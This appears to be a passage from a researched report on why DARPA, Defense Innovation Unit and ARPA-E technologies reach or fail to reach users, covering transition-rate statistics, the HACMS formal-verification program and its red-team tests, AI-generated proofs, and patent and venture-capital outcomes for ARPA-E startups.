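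Two other changes may help DARPA find demand earlier. The Adaptive Capabilities Office takes program managers on training missions with active military units because many know their research field well but have little direct understanding of the battlefield, according to DARPA's *About the Adaptive Capabilities Office*. DefenseScoop's *DARPA renamed and reshaped 2 key technology offices* (2026) reports that DARPA also intends to work with more startups and with the non-defense businesses of large companies, such as agriculture or pharmaceuticals. A medical technology with no military buyer might then find a commercial one.

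### Why other Pentagon programs report higher rates

Some Pentagon organizations publish transition rates, which can make DARPA's vagueness look worse than it is. The Defense Innovation Unit, which the Pentagon set up in 2015 to bring commercial technology into the military quickly, says 51 percent of its completed prototypes have moved to production. The figure covers fiscal years 2016 to 2023 and comes from GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025).

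The unit works in almost the opposite order from DARPA. It starts with a problem that a military organization wants to solve and checks that a commercial market exists for the solution. Then it asks companies for a pitch, typically no more than five pages or 15 slides, and pays the ones it chooses to adapt their technology. A prototype is supposed to take one to two years.

The military partners also pay for most of the work, contributing more than 90 percent of the roughly $1.7 billion committed to prototypes in those years. In five of six projects that GAO examined, documents written before the award identified a possible route to adoption. The unit went ahead with one of these because the partner had included money for the next stage in its future budget. Demand, the factor that some DARPA programs lack, is practically a requirement for starting a project at the unit.

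The 51 percent also depends on counting projects rather than agreements. The unit signed 450 prototype agreements and moved 62 of them to production, about 14 percent. The 51 percent is a share only of projects with at least one completed prototype, and a project can include several agreements with competing companies. In a project to replace the Navy's small underwater drones, two companies finished their prototypes in 2019, and the Navy gave one of them a production contract in 2023. Only one of the two agreements led to production, but the project still gave the Navy its replacement drone.

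The 14 percent figure understates success, because many of the 450 agreements were still running and the military never intended to buy every competing prototype. The 51 percent figure better measures whether customers got something, but it has little bearing on DARPA, which often starts before there is a product or a customer.

Even with a committed partner, about half of these projects did not reach production or had not reached it yet. Officials at the unit considered this a reasonable level of risk. They noted that even if a prototype works, the office that wants it may have trouble finding long-term funding. In 2023 the unit concluded that its work had produced a limited effect, partly because the Pentagon finds it hard to buy new technology in large quantities. It then changed its strategy to focus on the military's most urgent needs.

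Three prototyping programs run by the Pentagon's research and engineering office report even higher rates. In fiscal year 2023, 42 of their 50 projects transitioned, or 84 percent, according to GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026). In 2024, 11 of 14 did, or 79 percent, but that count excludes one of the three programs, whose projects were still under way.

| | What the rate is based on | What counts as success | Rate |
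|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, 2010–2014 | 150 completed programs | Eight kinds of outcome, including use in another DARPA program | No reliable figure |
| Defense Innovation Unit, 2016–2023 | Projects with at least one completed prototype | A move to production | 51% |
| Three prototyping programs, 2023 | 50 projects | Transfer to a program of record | 84% |
| Two of the same programs, 2024 | 14 projects | Transfer to a program of record | 79% |

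The prototyping programs have higher transition rates than DARPA even though they define success more strictly. They count a project as "no transition" if it missed its technical objectives or failed to inform a military program, but it is unclear how they count a project that informed a program without becoming part of it. Their projects last one to three years and aim at needs that the military has already identified. In the largest of the three programs, the services typically pay at least half the cost.

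In June 2025 the Pentagon proposed to cancel the Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, even though the program had reported that 19 of its 23 projects transitioned in 2023. An official said it was no longer a priority for Pentagon leaders. The program paid for experiments with equipment that several services could use together. Navy officials complained that the chosen projects did not always match their priorities. Army officials had first understood the program to be "free money" and then learned that their other research funding would shrink to pay for it.

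### Money, authority and fair tests

The Pentagon is also trying to improve its records. In August 2022 three of its senior officials agreed on a wider definition of transition, which had generally meant putting a technology into an acquisition program. It now also includes equipment that goes straight to the forces and technology that moves to industry or another government agency. A Transition Tracking Action Group, formally established in February 2024, collects the data. That work was still under way in August 2025.

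The wider definition makes sense for research that reaches the military through commercial products. But it will tend to raise reported rates without any change in what soldiers receive, so figures from before and after 2022 will be hard to compare.

The data are also incomplete. An official in the research and engineering office estimated that the office hears about only 70 to 80 percent of the military services' current technology projects. Officials there blame the services' slow replies and suspicion about how the office will use the information. Air Force officials disagree and say the office already receives more data than it has the staff to analyze.

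Better records would not give the office power over what the services buy. Its officials told GAO that joint commanders had several times asked for a technology that was ready, but no service had budgeted for it. They also said the research office had to do the work on the Joint Fires Network, a prototype meant for several services, because it was unclear which service should lead it. Assault Breaker had much the same difficulty forty years earlier.

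The research office generally has less than two weeks to examine the services' research budgets, and it sees only the top-line figures. It has to rely on persuasion to get anything changed. GAO recommended that Congress consider giving the office authority to certify those budgets, as other Pentagon offices do for spending on testing, cybersecurity and information technology. That authority would give the office a formal say in the services' research plans, but if it judged those plans badly, it could push the services to adopt technology they have good reason to refuse.

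The Pentagon has some money to fund finished technology until the normal budget can cover it. A program created in fiscal year 2022 buys the first production units from smaller or less traditional defense companies. Michael (2026), in *Science and Technology Posture*, told Congress that the program had spent more than $800 million on 32 projects in the past year. Emil Michael heads the research and engineering office and has brought DARPA, the Defense Innovation Unit and several other organizations into a single structure under him. He promised that a breakthrough would now have "a clear and rapid pathway" from idea to prototype to full delivery. In the same statement, he described two DARPA technology challenges and a demonstration of self-driving vehicles alongside Army units, but he did not name a DARPA product that a military service had recently adopted.

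Winchell was more cautious in his May 2026 talk. When asked for the biggest barrier to getting DARPA's technology into use, he answered, "It depends." He said each program, manager and buyer has different constraints, but he thought the process for setting military requirements and buying equipment was the best place to make improvements. He said a new technology can displace an old one if both go through a fair test of what matters to soldiers, but many people do not want such tests because they want to keep their existing systems.

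This explanation is convenient for the head of DARPA because it blames the buyers, and Zoldi gives no example of an unfair test. But it fits the Javelin missile's shoot-off better than it fits the Army's mishandling of the Aquila drone.

Winchell's favorite transition happened at "negative three months", when another government agency began carrying out a DARPA idea before DARPA's own program had formally started, and DARPA paid nothing. This would be an odd standard for the whole agency, because ideas that someone else will fund immediately need DARPA's support least. A fair test would not have helped Predicting Health and Disease much either, because such a test helps only when a potential buyer wants to know whether the new technology is better than the old one.

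## Formal verification of military software: a proven method that spread slowly

Starting in 2012, researchers in DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) rebuilt the software of a small drone and a full-size helicopter. Professional hackers could not take over either aircraft, even with the complete source code. The last test flight took place in February 2017. Eight years later, Albon reported in *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* (2025) that the tools were "idling" and that DARPA officials were still trying to get military managers to use them.

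HACMS used formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that software or hardware meets a written specification. A test tries some of the inputs a program might receive, while a proof covers all of them if its assumptions hold. For decades such proofs were practical only for very small programs. Two newer results, CompCert and seL4, gave DARPA some confidence that HACMS could work. CompCert is a verified compiler that translates C code into machine instructions, and seL4 is a verified kernel from Australia. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program may do.

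### The drone, the helicopter and the red team

HACMS worked on vehicles in pairs. Every researcher had access to the first air vehicle, a hobbyist's quadcopter with open-source software, but only Boeing's engineers could work on the second, the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. Researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter. Boeing, a likely adopter, was therefore learning the method while DARPA was still paying for it.

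DARPA hired a red team of professional hackers to attack the vehicles at the start and again after each of three 18-month phases. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the red team had six weeks, all the documents and all the source code, but could attack only from a distance. The program's managers excluded physical attacks because those are hard to carry out on many vehicles at once. *DARPA's HACMS Program* (Fisher) adds that the hackers sat in on design meetings.

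The red team connected to the original quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. Boeing's engineers had been confident that nobody could hack the original helicopter, according to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, but the red team soon reached its flight-control computer and could have crashed it.

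In the first phase the researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. They wrote much of it in Ivory, a new programming language from the company Galois that rules out memory errors, a common way for attackers to get in. They then proved three properties of the whole system:

- The software is memory-safe, so attacks that rely on memory errors do not work.
- The quadcopter drops every message that is malformed or does not come from an authenticated sender.
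- Every proper, authenticated message that reaches the quadcopter eventually gets through to the motor controller.

The third property does not guarantee that messages arrive, since an enemy can still jam the radio. The new software also lacked some of the old software's functions, including about a fifth of the satellite navigation. But after six weeks the red team had not found a way to break into it.

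### How seL4 isolated old code

Few military systems are small enough to rewrite almost completely, so in the second phase the researchers left some unverified software in place and used seL4 to contain it.

A program running on seL4 can use a piece of memory or send a message only if it holds a "capability", a kind of key that names one object and the actions allowed on it. The kernel's developers proved that its code does exactly what its specification describes. They also proved that, in a properly configured system, no program can gain more rights than the designers gave it, or change or read data it has no right to. The proof about reading data doesn't cover timing leaks, where a program learns something from how long another one takes.

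The developers explain in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* how Boeing converted the helicopter's mission computer, which talks to the ground station and directs the flight computer:

1. The engineers moved all of the old software, including its Linux operating system, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This did not make it any safer, but it made the next step possible.
2. They split the software into several virtual machines that could exchange only the messages they needed.
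3. They rewrote the critical parts (communication, encryption and mission management) to run directly on seL4, and left the camera software in its Linux virtual machine.
4. They assessed the security of the whole system, based on how the parts were connected and how far each could be trusted.

Boeing's own engineers did most of this work, although they were not experts in verification. Flight tests of the helicopter began 18 months ahead of schedule, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

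DARPA then gave the red team full administrator rights on the Linux side, as if it had already broken in. From there, the team wrecked the quadcopter's camera software in mid-air but could not affect its flight. In the final test in Arizona, the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. Some subsystems failed, but the helicopter stayed on course and the pilot never touched the controls. Hackers at the DEF CON convention also failed to take over the quadcopter in 2021, according to the seL4 project.

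A few weeks of failed attacks would not be very strong evidence alone, since better hackers might have succeeded with more time. The proofs cover every possible input, but they depend on assumptions that may be wrong. HACMS is convincing because it had both kinds of evidence. DARPA slightly overstates the result when it says the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to remain stuck. The developers acknowledge that the last step, from proofs about the kernel to the security of the whole aircraft, was an informal argument. The program also assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

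### Why the military did not follow

Fisher and colleagues, who managed HACMS, hoped that the military would start to require proofs in its contracts, that companies would build up the skills to supply them, and that the same companies would then make safer pacemakers and insulin pumps. In the program's third phase, researchers worked with the managers of several military systems, including ground robots, self-driving trucks, satellites and shipboard controls, to study which HACMS tools might help. Each study produced a report, and some included a small demonstration. In the defense act it passed in 2018, Congress told the Pentagon to study methods like those of HACMS but did not require anyone to use them.

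HACMS had three of the four factors that GAO associated with transition: it met its technical goals, DARPA kept funding the field, and a likely adopter took part. The fourth, demand, was much weaker. Fisher, who later became head of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, said in 2025 that the Pentagon suffers from "learned helplessness" about software flaws. Officials assume they cannot prevent attacks and so concentrate on repairs. This explanation blames DARPA's customers, but they also had practical reasons to hold back.

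A 2006 estimate put the number of formal methods experts at fewer than 5,000 worldwide. The methods that give the strongest guarantees generally required someone with a PhD in the subject. DARPA lists a steep learning curve and unpolished tools among the methods' drawbacks.

**Cost.** The table shows some of the systems that Fisher and colleagues compared. A person-year is one person's work for a year.

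| Verified system | Size | Effort | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | 10,000 lines of code, 480,000 of proof | 13 person-years | 227 processor cycles to pass a message, against 206 for an unverified kernel |
| CompCert compiler | 42,000 lines in total | 3 person-years | Its programs run 12% slower than those from a standard compiler with common settings |
| FSCQ file system | 24,000 lines in total | Under 5 person-years | 80% of the speed of a simple unverified file system |
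| CertiKOS hypervisor | 2,000 lines of code, 18,500 of proof | 1 person-year | Less than twice as slow on most tests |
| Quark web browser | 5,500 lines in total | Half a person-year | 24% overhead on ten websites |

Of the 13 person-years spent on seL4, two went to designing and writing the kernel and 11 to proving it correct. The team spent another nine on proof tools and methods, so the proof took about 20 person-years, ten times the effort of designing and writing the kernel. Most of the other systems were research prototypes, and finished products might have taken more work.

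This cost explains less of the slow spread than it seems to. The Australian team had finished the original proof before HACMS began, and anyone can use seL4 for free, so Boeing did not have to prove it again. seL4's developers even argue that this approach can now cost less than traditional testing for systems like the helicopter's. That may be true where isolating the parts from each other is enough to make the system secure. If security depends on what a large component does, someone has to verify that component as well. Andronick (2018), one of the project's leaders, concluded in the talk *seL4 & Family* that verified software also had to be fast and cheap before anyone would deploy it.

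A weapon may stay in service for decades, and changes to a verified kernel can require changes to its proof, so a buyer depends on the few people who can do that work. When Heiser, Klein and Andronick published *seL4 in Australia* in 2020, they worked at the University of New South Wales and Data61, a part of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. CSIRO withdrew its support for the group in 2021. The research continued at the university, where Heiser (2023), in *seL4 Deployments & seL4 Research at TS*, told students about projects to make the kernel easier to use and to verify device drivers. Even so, a cautious program office might well have hesitated to build on a kernel whose developers had just lost a main backer.

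Aircraft software has to satisfy certification standards such as DO-178, which prescribe a careful development process and greatly increase costs. Even CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, needed separate qualification before the aviation industry could use it. Fisher and colleagues suggested that companies could shift some of their certification effort to proofs. This saves money only if the certifying authority accepts a proof in place of some of the usual tests, because otherwise the company pays for both.

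Software companies are seldom liable for damage caused by their bugs. Fisher said of the government's approach, "We pay billions of dollars after the fact to go fix these problems." If the customer pays for repairs, most of the benefit goes to the customer when a contractor spends its own money on preventing bugs. A proof also delays delivery. Fisher and colleagues thought some industries would never pay for full proofs unless regulators, courts or insurers made them.

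Two technology companies adopted lighter versions of the method voluntarily. Facebook built a tool called INFER that checks each change to its apps in under ten minutes, and programmers must fix what it finds before their code goes in. INFER guarantees only that two types of error are absent. At Amazon, an engineer wanted his colleagues to use model checking, an automated search through all the states a design can reach. He avoided the technical name and advertised it as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code", and it caught on. Both companies run the software they write and suffer when it fails, which gives them a motive that a defense contractor may lack. Their tools also took much less work to use than a full proof, so it is hard to tell whether motive or ease of use mattered more.

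### The Capstone and the Accelerator

DARPA first responded with more research. It funded programs on old code, on certification and on checking the files and messages a computer receives. One of these programs, PROVERS, is developing tools to guide ordinary engineers toward designs that are easy to verify and to reduce the work of repairing a proof after the code changes. Better tools could address the shortage of experts, but someone still had to persuade a weapons program to try them. In 2024, DARPA complained that this took more effort than most of its programs could manage.

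DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes a program of the same name that pays for that trial. A military service chooses a system it already operates. DARPA and the service share the cost of applying the tools to it for about 24 months, and record how much more resilient the software becomes and how much money, time and expertise this takes. HACMS had tested whether hackers could get in, and the Capstone is also supposed to show program offices what they would have to spend to prevent this. The lessons go into a guide for other programs.

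The Air Force was the first to name a system, choosing the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone made by General Atomics, in June 2025. Testing a typical software upgrade for an older weapon can take 12 to 18 months, according to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025). The tools can analyze existing code while programmers are still working on it, and can produce some of the evidence needed for airworthiness and security approval. This gives program offices a stronger reason to adopt the tools than HACMS did, because an office that is not very worried about hackers may still want its upgrades a year sooner.

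The Air Force team picked the Reaper because technical and cultural barriers were lower there than elsewhere. That makes sense for a first attempt, but the work may cost more on a more complicated aircraft or in a less willing organization. Oren Edwards, the chief engineer of the Air Force division involved, used the term "valley of death" for the belief that a program needs massive investments before it sees any benefit, which he considers a misperception. A cheap success on the Reaper would support him, at least for similar programs. DARPA is also working on further trials with the Army, the Navy and NASA.

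DARPA announced a second scheme, the Resilient Software Systems Accelerator, at a meeting in Arlington that month, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DARPA Calls on Industry to Assist With Improving, Strengthening DoD Cybersecurity* (2025). It offers seed money to companies that make formal-methods tools if they team up with a defense contractor. Each project lasts 18 months. A red team first looks for weaknesses in a military system, the partners apply the tool, and a second assessment measures what changed and how much work it took. With several such projects, DARPA could compare results across contractors, which it could not do with only one helicopter and one quadcopter.

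If the Reaper project started when the Air Force announced it, it should end around mid-2027. DARPA's descriptions of the two schemes include goals and schedules but no results so far. DARPA does say that "many" of its formal-methods tools have already moved to the military services for further development and operational use, both of which it calls "transition". In the same announcement, it calls for urgent, broader adoption.

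Both schemes lower the cost of a first try. They do less to change incentives, because a contractor may have no reason to continue once the seed money runs out. The guide would probably have more effect if the services used it to write requirements into their contracts, as the HACMS managers hoped in 2017.

### What AI has made cheaper

While DARPA was organizing these trials, AI made the proofs far easier to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude, the company's AI model, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and a company called Theorem did the work in a few weeks.

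Anthropic and Theorem started from existing tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which are small programs that feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to check for crashes. They turned the expected outcome of each test into a mathematical statement that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program finishes normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq, a proof checker, confirmed them. The proofs cover 239 of these test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude also fixed bugs it found along the way.

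In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) puts Claude's output at a billion lines of Rocq, about two thousand times the length of the original seL4 proof. The comparison overstates Claude's achievement, since an AI model has little reason to be brief, but no team of human experts could have written that much in a few weeks.

The new proofs also cover a simpler property than the seL4 proof did. "It never crashes" means the same thing for every program, so nobody had to specify what each of the 123 libraries should do. The seL4 proof required a description of a correct kernel, and Fisher and colleagues name the difficulty of writing one as one reason the proof took so long. The HACMS rule about authenticated messages also required someone to decide whose commands the quadcopter should obey. The Anthropic proofs apply to programs that do one thing at a time on a simplified model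 of a RISC-V processor and Linux, and they do not rule out other bugs in the libraries.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing what to prove and how to model the system. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but the history of CompCert, a formally verified C compiler, supports their claim. In 2011 a project that tested C compilers with random programs found 325 bugs. The few in CompCert were all in a part without a proof or in the model of the hardware. Six years' worth of processor time turned up no bugs in the verified part.

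Keles has a related concern about AI-generated proofs. When a proof took a specialist team years, the team's reputation and expert review gave readers some assurance that it had proved something worthwhile. Nobody can review proofs as carefully when AI produces them by the thousand, and a flawless proof of a trivial property looks much like a useful one. An aircraft certifier could leave a billion lines of proof to a proof checker, but would still have to read the specification and decide whether it describes a safe aircraft. Specifications are also central to ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which builds on HACMS.

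AI seems to be easing the shortage of experts. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from Galois, the company behind Ivory, had earlier reported that Claude could complete many difficult proof steps but still needed a human to manage the project. A week after Anthropic's announcement, the security company Zellic published a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86 processors, which are much more common than RISC-V and harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes the approach as frontier models combined with expert guidance. One expert can now do far more, but a weapons program still needs to find that expert.

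The effect on incentives is harder to predict. Hansen (2026), in *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language*, thinks even perfect AI provers would achieve little unless working engineers knew about verified code and asked for it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* also predicts that organizational inertia will outlast the technical problems. But AI has made bugs easy to find and exploit, so leaving them in has become more dangerous. Keles thinks AI therefore makes verification more valuable as well as easier. A contractor that ignored HACMS in 2017 might reconsider if attackers with AI could break into its products within days, especially if its customers stopped paying for the repairs.

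Anthropic and Theorem also needed no permission to begin, because the libraries and their tests were public. The Reaper is a weapon in service, so the Air Force and General Atomics have to provide its code before an AI model can prove anything about it. Afterwards they have to accept any repairs, repeat the approvals and update the proofs with each upgrade.

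## ARPA-E's energy startups: more patents, no clear business advantage

ARPA-E has no military service to buy its prototypes, so it tries to prepare its researchers for private investors and customers while still funding them. The most detailed test of the results follows 25 startups that won awards in fiscal year 2010, the agency's first year of grants. Over the next four years, they filed patents at about twice the rate of similar companies, but they were not clearly better at raising venture capital, staying in business or being acquired.

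### Plans, advisers and red lights

Every ARPA-E project has a technology-to-market adviser as well as a program director. The agency started this work around 2011 and had 13 people doing it by the time of the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). Most had trained in science or engineering and gained business experience later. The adviser agrees on commercial milestones with the research team before the award starts, then helps the team study costs, meet possible customers and look for its next funding. Cost targets are often built into the research. One ARPA-E program on grid storage, for example, had a target of less than $100 per kilowatt-hour.

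Research teams usually have to cover part of a project's cost, typically at least 5 to 20 percent under a grant. The requirement is meant to show that they are serious and to bring in partners who could sell the product, though some people told the National Academies that it kept small companies away.

Every quarter the program director rates each project green, yellow or red. Red means the project has missed major milestones and may not recover. Only 7 percent of the ratings were red, and a red project had about a one in three chance of a better rating the next quarter. The agency's director decides whether to end a project. By August 2016 ARPA-E had completed 210 projects and cancelled 25, or roughly one in ten of those that had ended. It changed projects much more often than it cancelled them, adding or removing milestones in at least 45 percent.

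Ending weak projects saves money for better ones, but it doesn't create buyers for those that succeed. The advisers are meant to help find buyers, and their value seems to depend on the team. Young companies, especially university spinoffs, told the National Academies that the advice worked well, while companies with marketing experience got little from it. The assessment committee suggested making full market plans optional. It also worried that early projects might have to spend time seeking investors before anyone knew whether the technology worked, and it thought it unreasonable to expect any technology to get from concept to market within a three-year award.

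### SWITCHES and the missing manufacturers

SWITCHES, an ARPA-E program that began funding projects in 2014, shows the benefits and limits of this preparation. It funded work on power transistors, which control large electric currents in solar equipment, electric cars and industrial motors. More than 95 percent of industrial power electronics used silicon transistors, which become less and less efficient above 400 to 500 volts. Transistors made from wide-bandgap semiconductors can handle higher voltages and waste less energy. They also switch faster, so the equipment around them can be smaller.

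The obstacle was cost, so ARPA-E wanted a transistor rated at 1,200 volts and 100 amps for less than 10 cents per amp, or under $10, which would make it competitive with silicon. It funded 14 projects: 11 on gallium nitride, two on diamond and one on silicon carbide. About half worked on the transistors and half on better crystals to build them on. The program required a technology-to-market plan, and staff were in touch with each team at least ten times a year. ARPA-E cancelled two projects within two years.

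The National Academies committee liked the management and the choice of projects. Its main criticism was that the program had hardly any "catchers", meaning participants who could manufacture the result. It listed 11 notable companies in the field, including Infineon, Panasonic and Texas Instruments, and found only one, Transphorm, formally involved.

A good three-year project would leave a team with a promising device that still needed two to five years of steady funding before anyone could manufacture it at an acceptable cost. In computer chips, Intel paid for that stage itself, while IBM and Samsung shared the expense with partners. Most of the companies working on wide-bandgap transistors were too small to do either. The large producers already had cheap silicon and established suppliers, and the committee expected them to switch only if a competitor seemed likely to beat them. In the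 early 1990s, for example, a newcomer, Nichia, upset the established makers of light-emitting diodes with blue and green ones made from gallium nitride.

ARPA-E could perhaps have tried harder to recruit the big manufacturers, but Congress had told it to work on things that industry was unlikely to do alone. A program that Infineon was eager to join would have needed public money less. The manufacturers' lack of interest justified SWITCHES, but it also made the program's results harder to hand over to them.

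### The 25 startups

Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, in *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, which appeared in Nature Energy in 2020, assembled data on 1,287 American clean-technology companies founded between 2005 and 2010. They compared the 25 that ARPA-E funded in fiscal year 2010 with three other groups:

- **Rejected applicants:** startups that ARPA-E turned down that year but publicly listed as "encouraged", which suggests that it thought well of them.
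- **EERE awardees:** startups with 2010 awards from the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy, a much larger part of the Department of Energy that mostly follows established technology roadmaps.
- **Other startups:** companies that belonged to neither group and had no ARPA-E award.

For each company, they recorded the number of successful patent applications filed from 2011 to 2014 and the venture capital raised from 2011 to 2017. They also checked whether the company was still in business in December 2019, and whether another company had bought it or it had sold shares to the public. Either kind of sale is called an "exit" because early investors can then cash out, and a company that had exited counted as a survivor.

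A simple comparison would have overstated ARPA-E's effect, because the agency had picked companies that were already ahead. Before 2010, 56 percent of its awardees had raised venture capital, compared with 18 percent of rejected applicants. Goldstein and colleagues therefore adjusted for differences between the companies. When they adjusted only for age and line of business, ARPA-E's startups filed patents at about four times the rate of the other startups. Adjusting for earlier patents and venture capital as well reduced this to about twice the rate, so the awardees probably had much of their lead before the award.

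They then repeated the analysis on 238 companies matched on the same characteristics, including 23 of ARPA-E's 25. The table shows their coefficients for this matched sample as ratios relative to the other startups, so 1 means no difference. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| | ARPA-E awardees | Rejected applicants | EERE awardees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | 2.2 (1.5–3.2) | 0.6 (0.3–1.2) | 0.8 (0.6–1.2) |
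| Venture capital raised | 1.9 (0.7–5.1) | 0.1 (0.01–0.9) | 1.8 (1.1–2.8) |
| Odds of an exit | 0.7 (0.2–2.5) | 0.2 (0.05–1.1) | 1.0 (0.2–4.1) |
| Odds of survival | 1.4 (0.4–4.8) | 0.3 (0.1–0.99) | 0.8 (0.1–10) |

The patent result is the only one for ARPA-E's startups whose whole range lies above 1, the value that means no difference from the other startups. For venture capital, the data are consistent with ARPA-E's startups raising anywhere from 30 percent less than the others to five times as much, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two groups raised the same amount. With 25 companies, even a doubling of the money raised could go undetected, and Goldstein and colleagues call the result tentative.

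EERE's startups raised an estimated 1.8 times as much venture capital as the others, a statistically significant difference. ARPA-E's estimate is larger, at 1.9, but is not statistically significant because it is less precise. However, I would not make much of EERE's advantage.

 In the full sample of 1,287 companies the estimate falls to about half the baseline and is no longer significant.

Patents are also an imperfect sign of invention. ARPA-E celebrates them, and its program directors may push companies to file more. Norm Augustine, who chaired the committee that proposed the agency, pointed out in Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* (2020) that some organizations get four or five patents where one would do. Extra filing probably doesn't explain all of the ARPA-E startups' lead in patents, because they were still ahead when Goldstein and colleagues gave more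 weight to patents cited by later ones.

### Better than the rejected, level with the rest

ARPA-E's awardees clearly outperformed the rejected applicants in business. If the two groups were equally good at raising venture capital, a gap as large as the one in the data would appear only about 1.4 percent of the time. But the awardees had no clear advantage over other startups. They look roughly average, while the rejected applicants look much worse than average, having raised about a tenth as much venture capital as the baseline group.

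One possible reason is that ARPA-E applicants start with a handicap, because their plans are riskier than most or need more capital. An award might then lift a company from well below average to about average. That would be a substantial achievement, but it would look like no effect in a comparison with startups that never had the handicap.

The other possibility is that ARPA-E picked the better companies. Goldstein and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap, because the agency had encouraged the rejected applicants, the analysis controls for earlier patents and capital, and ARPA-E tends to prefer uncertain proposals. But its program directors rely heavily on their own judgment and may notice a strong team or a weak business plan that doesn't appear in any database. Nobody can separate the two explanations unless the money is awarded at random.

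The comparison groups may also make the rejected applicants look less successful than they were. ARPA-E's public list covered only 18 percent of the applications it rejected, and the applicants on it had agreed to describe their technology in order to make useful contacts. A company that already had investors had less reason to join. The other startups came largely from a commercial database of "emerging and innovative companies", so they were probably more visible to investors than a typical startup.

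David Danielson, ARPA-E's first program director, objected that the study missed some of the agency's best results. He identified another $230 million in venture capital for the 25 startups. He also pointed to companies that grew out of ARPA-E's university projects, such as the battery maker QuantumScape, which came from Stanford. With these included, the $984 million in the study would nearly double. Goldstein replied that she and her colleagues had counted only companies that already existed at the time of the award, to compare like with like. That is a sound reason, but the restriction leaves out an important route to market. An analysis for the 2017 assessment found 20 companies formed after ARPA-E funding, and according to the National Academies all of them originated in universities.

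The National Academies' *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* reports that a newer evaluation, published in August 2026, found that companies with ARPA-E awards gained more patents and follow-on funding than rejected applicants. This agrees with the 2020 study, but comparing the two groups doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the award and how much to ARPA-E's choice of companies.

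### What $15.2 billion does not measure

ARPA-E's supporters usually cite much larger numbers. *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (Hiar, 2026) reports, from the same evaluation, that the agency has given more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects since 2009 and that at least 173 companies have formed as a result. Those companies have raised $15.2 billion from private investors. The AAU (2026), an association of research universities that receive some of the grants, advertises this as more than triple what ARPA-E spent.

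Some of these companies would have raised private money without ARPA-E, so the total they raised doesn't show that each public dollar brought in more than three private ones. In the 2020 study, 52 percent of ARPA-E's startups raised venture capital after 2010, compared with 40 percent of the baseline startups, which had no ARPA-E award. The agency's contribution is only the difference between what its companies raised and what they would have raised without it.

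For example, 1366 Technologies, a maker of silicon wafers for solar panels, had venture capital before ARPA-E gave it $4 million in 2010, and it raised more than $50 million afterwards. The award paid for basic research that led to the manufacturing process the company eventually chose. It may well have mattered a great deal, but nobody knows how much of the $50 million the company would have raised without it.

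The totals are also a poor measure of how many projects succeeded. In an earlier AAU count, 258 projects, about 15 percent of the total, had attracted nearly $15 billion. Such uneven results are normal for risky research, and Danielson thinks ARPA-E should be judged by its few biggest successes. In 2020 he calculated that three ARPA-E-backed companies were worth $8.5 billion, about 2.5 times everything the agency had spent, and loosely compared this to a 19 percent annual return for taxpayers. But taxpayers did not own the companies, and private investors had also paid to build them.

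Of the 63 electricity storage projects that ARPA-E funded through 2014, 20 had received follow-on funding by the time of the 2017 assessment. Only four companies had a product on the market at the end of 2015, and it was not entirely clear that ARPA-E had funded those products. Most of the companies had existed before their awards and already had a well-defined technical path. The assessment came early, since a new energy technology can take seven to ten years to mature.

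Better records of use would help, but the DOE Office of Inspector General (2026), the department's internal auditor, found that ARPA-E did not validate what awardees reported about the use of their inventions and had no procedures for doing so.

### The case for creating demand

Neither ARPA-E's managers nor Goldstein treated the 2020 study as evidence of failure. Goldstein thought the doubled patenting rate was the important finding, and added that people should know ARPA-E's risky bets had not done worse than safer ones. Arun Majumdar, the agency's first director, told Physics Today that "ARPA–E's job is not to create businesses" and that the agency was never supposed to bridge the valley of death.

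Majumdar is right that a research funder has little control over what happens in the market, but his argument is a little too convenient. The 2017 assessment praised ARPA-E for helping some companies at least partway through the valley of death, "as ARPA-E was established to do", and the agency advertises how much private money its projects attract.

Energy is a hard market for newcomers because most energy is a uniform product. Electricity from a new kind of plant runs a refrigerator no better than electricity from an old one, so the new plant has to compete on price from the beginning, when it is usually at its most expensive. Utilities put reliability and low rates first and earn modest returns, so they have little reason to experiment. A cleaner plant also gets no reward for avoiding pollution if its coal-fired rival does not pay for the damage it causes.

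Majumdar therefore wants the government to create demand. A tax on carbon emissions would make the older technology more expensive, a clean energy standard would require power companies to buy some cleaner power, and government purchases could give a new product its first customers. Investors would then have a better reason to fund the stage after ARPA-E. He said investors could make six times their money in five years from software, a return few energy companies can match. Goldstein and colleagues also call for purchasing programs, along with help from the national laboratories and more money for demonstrations.

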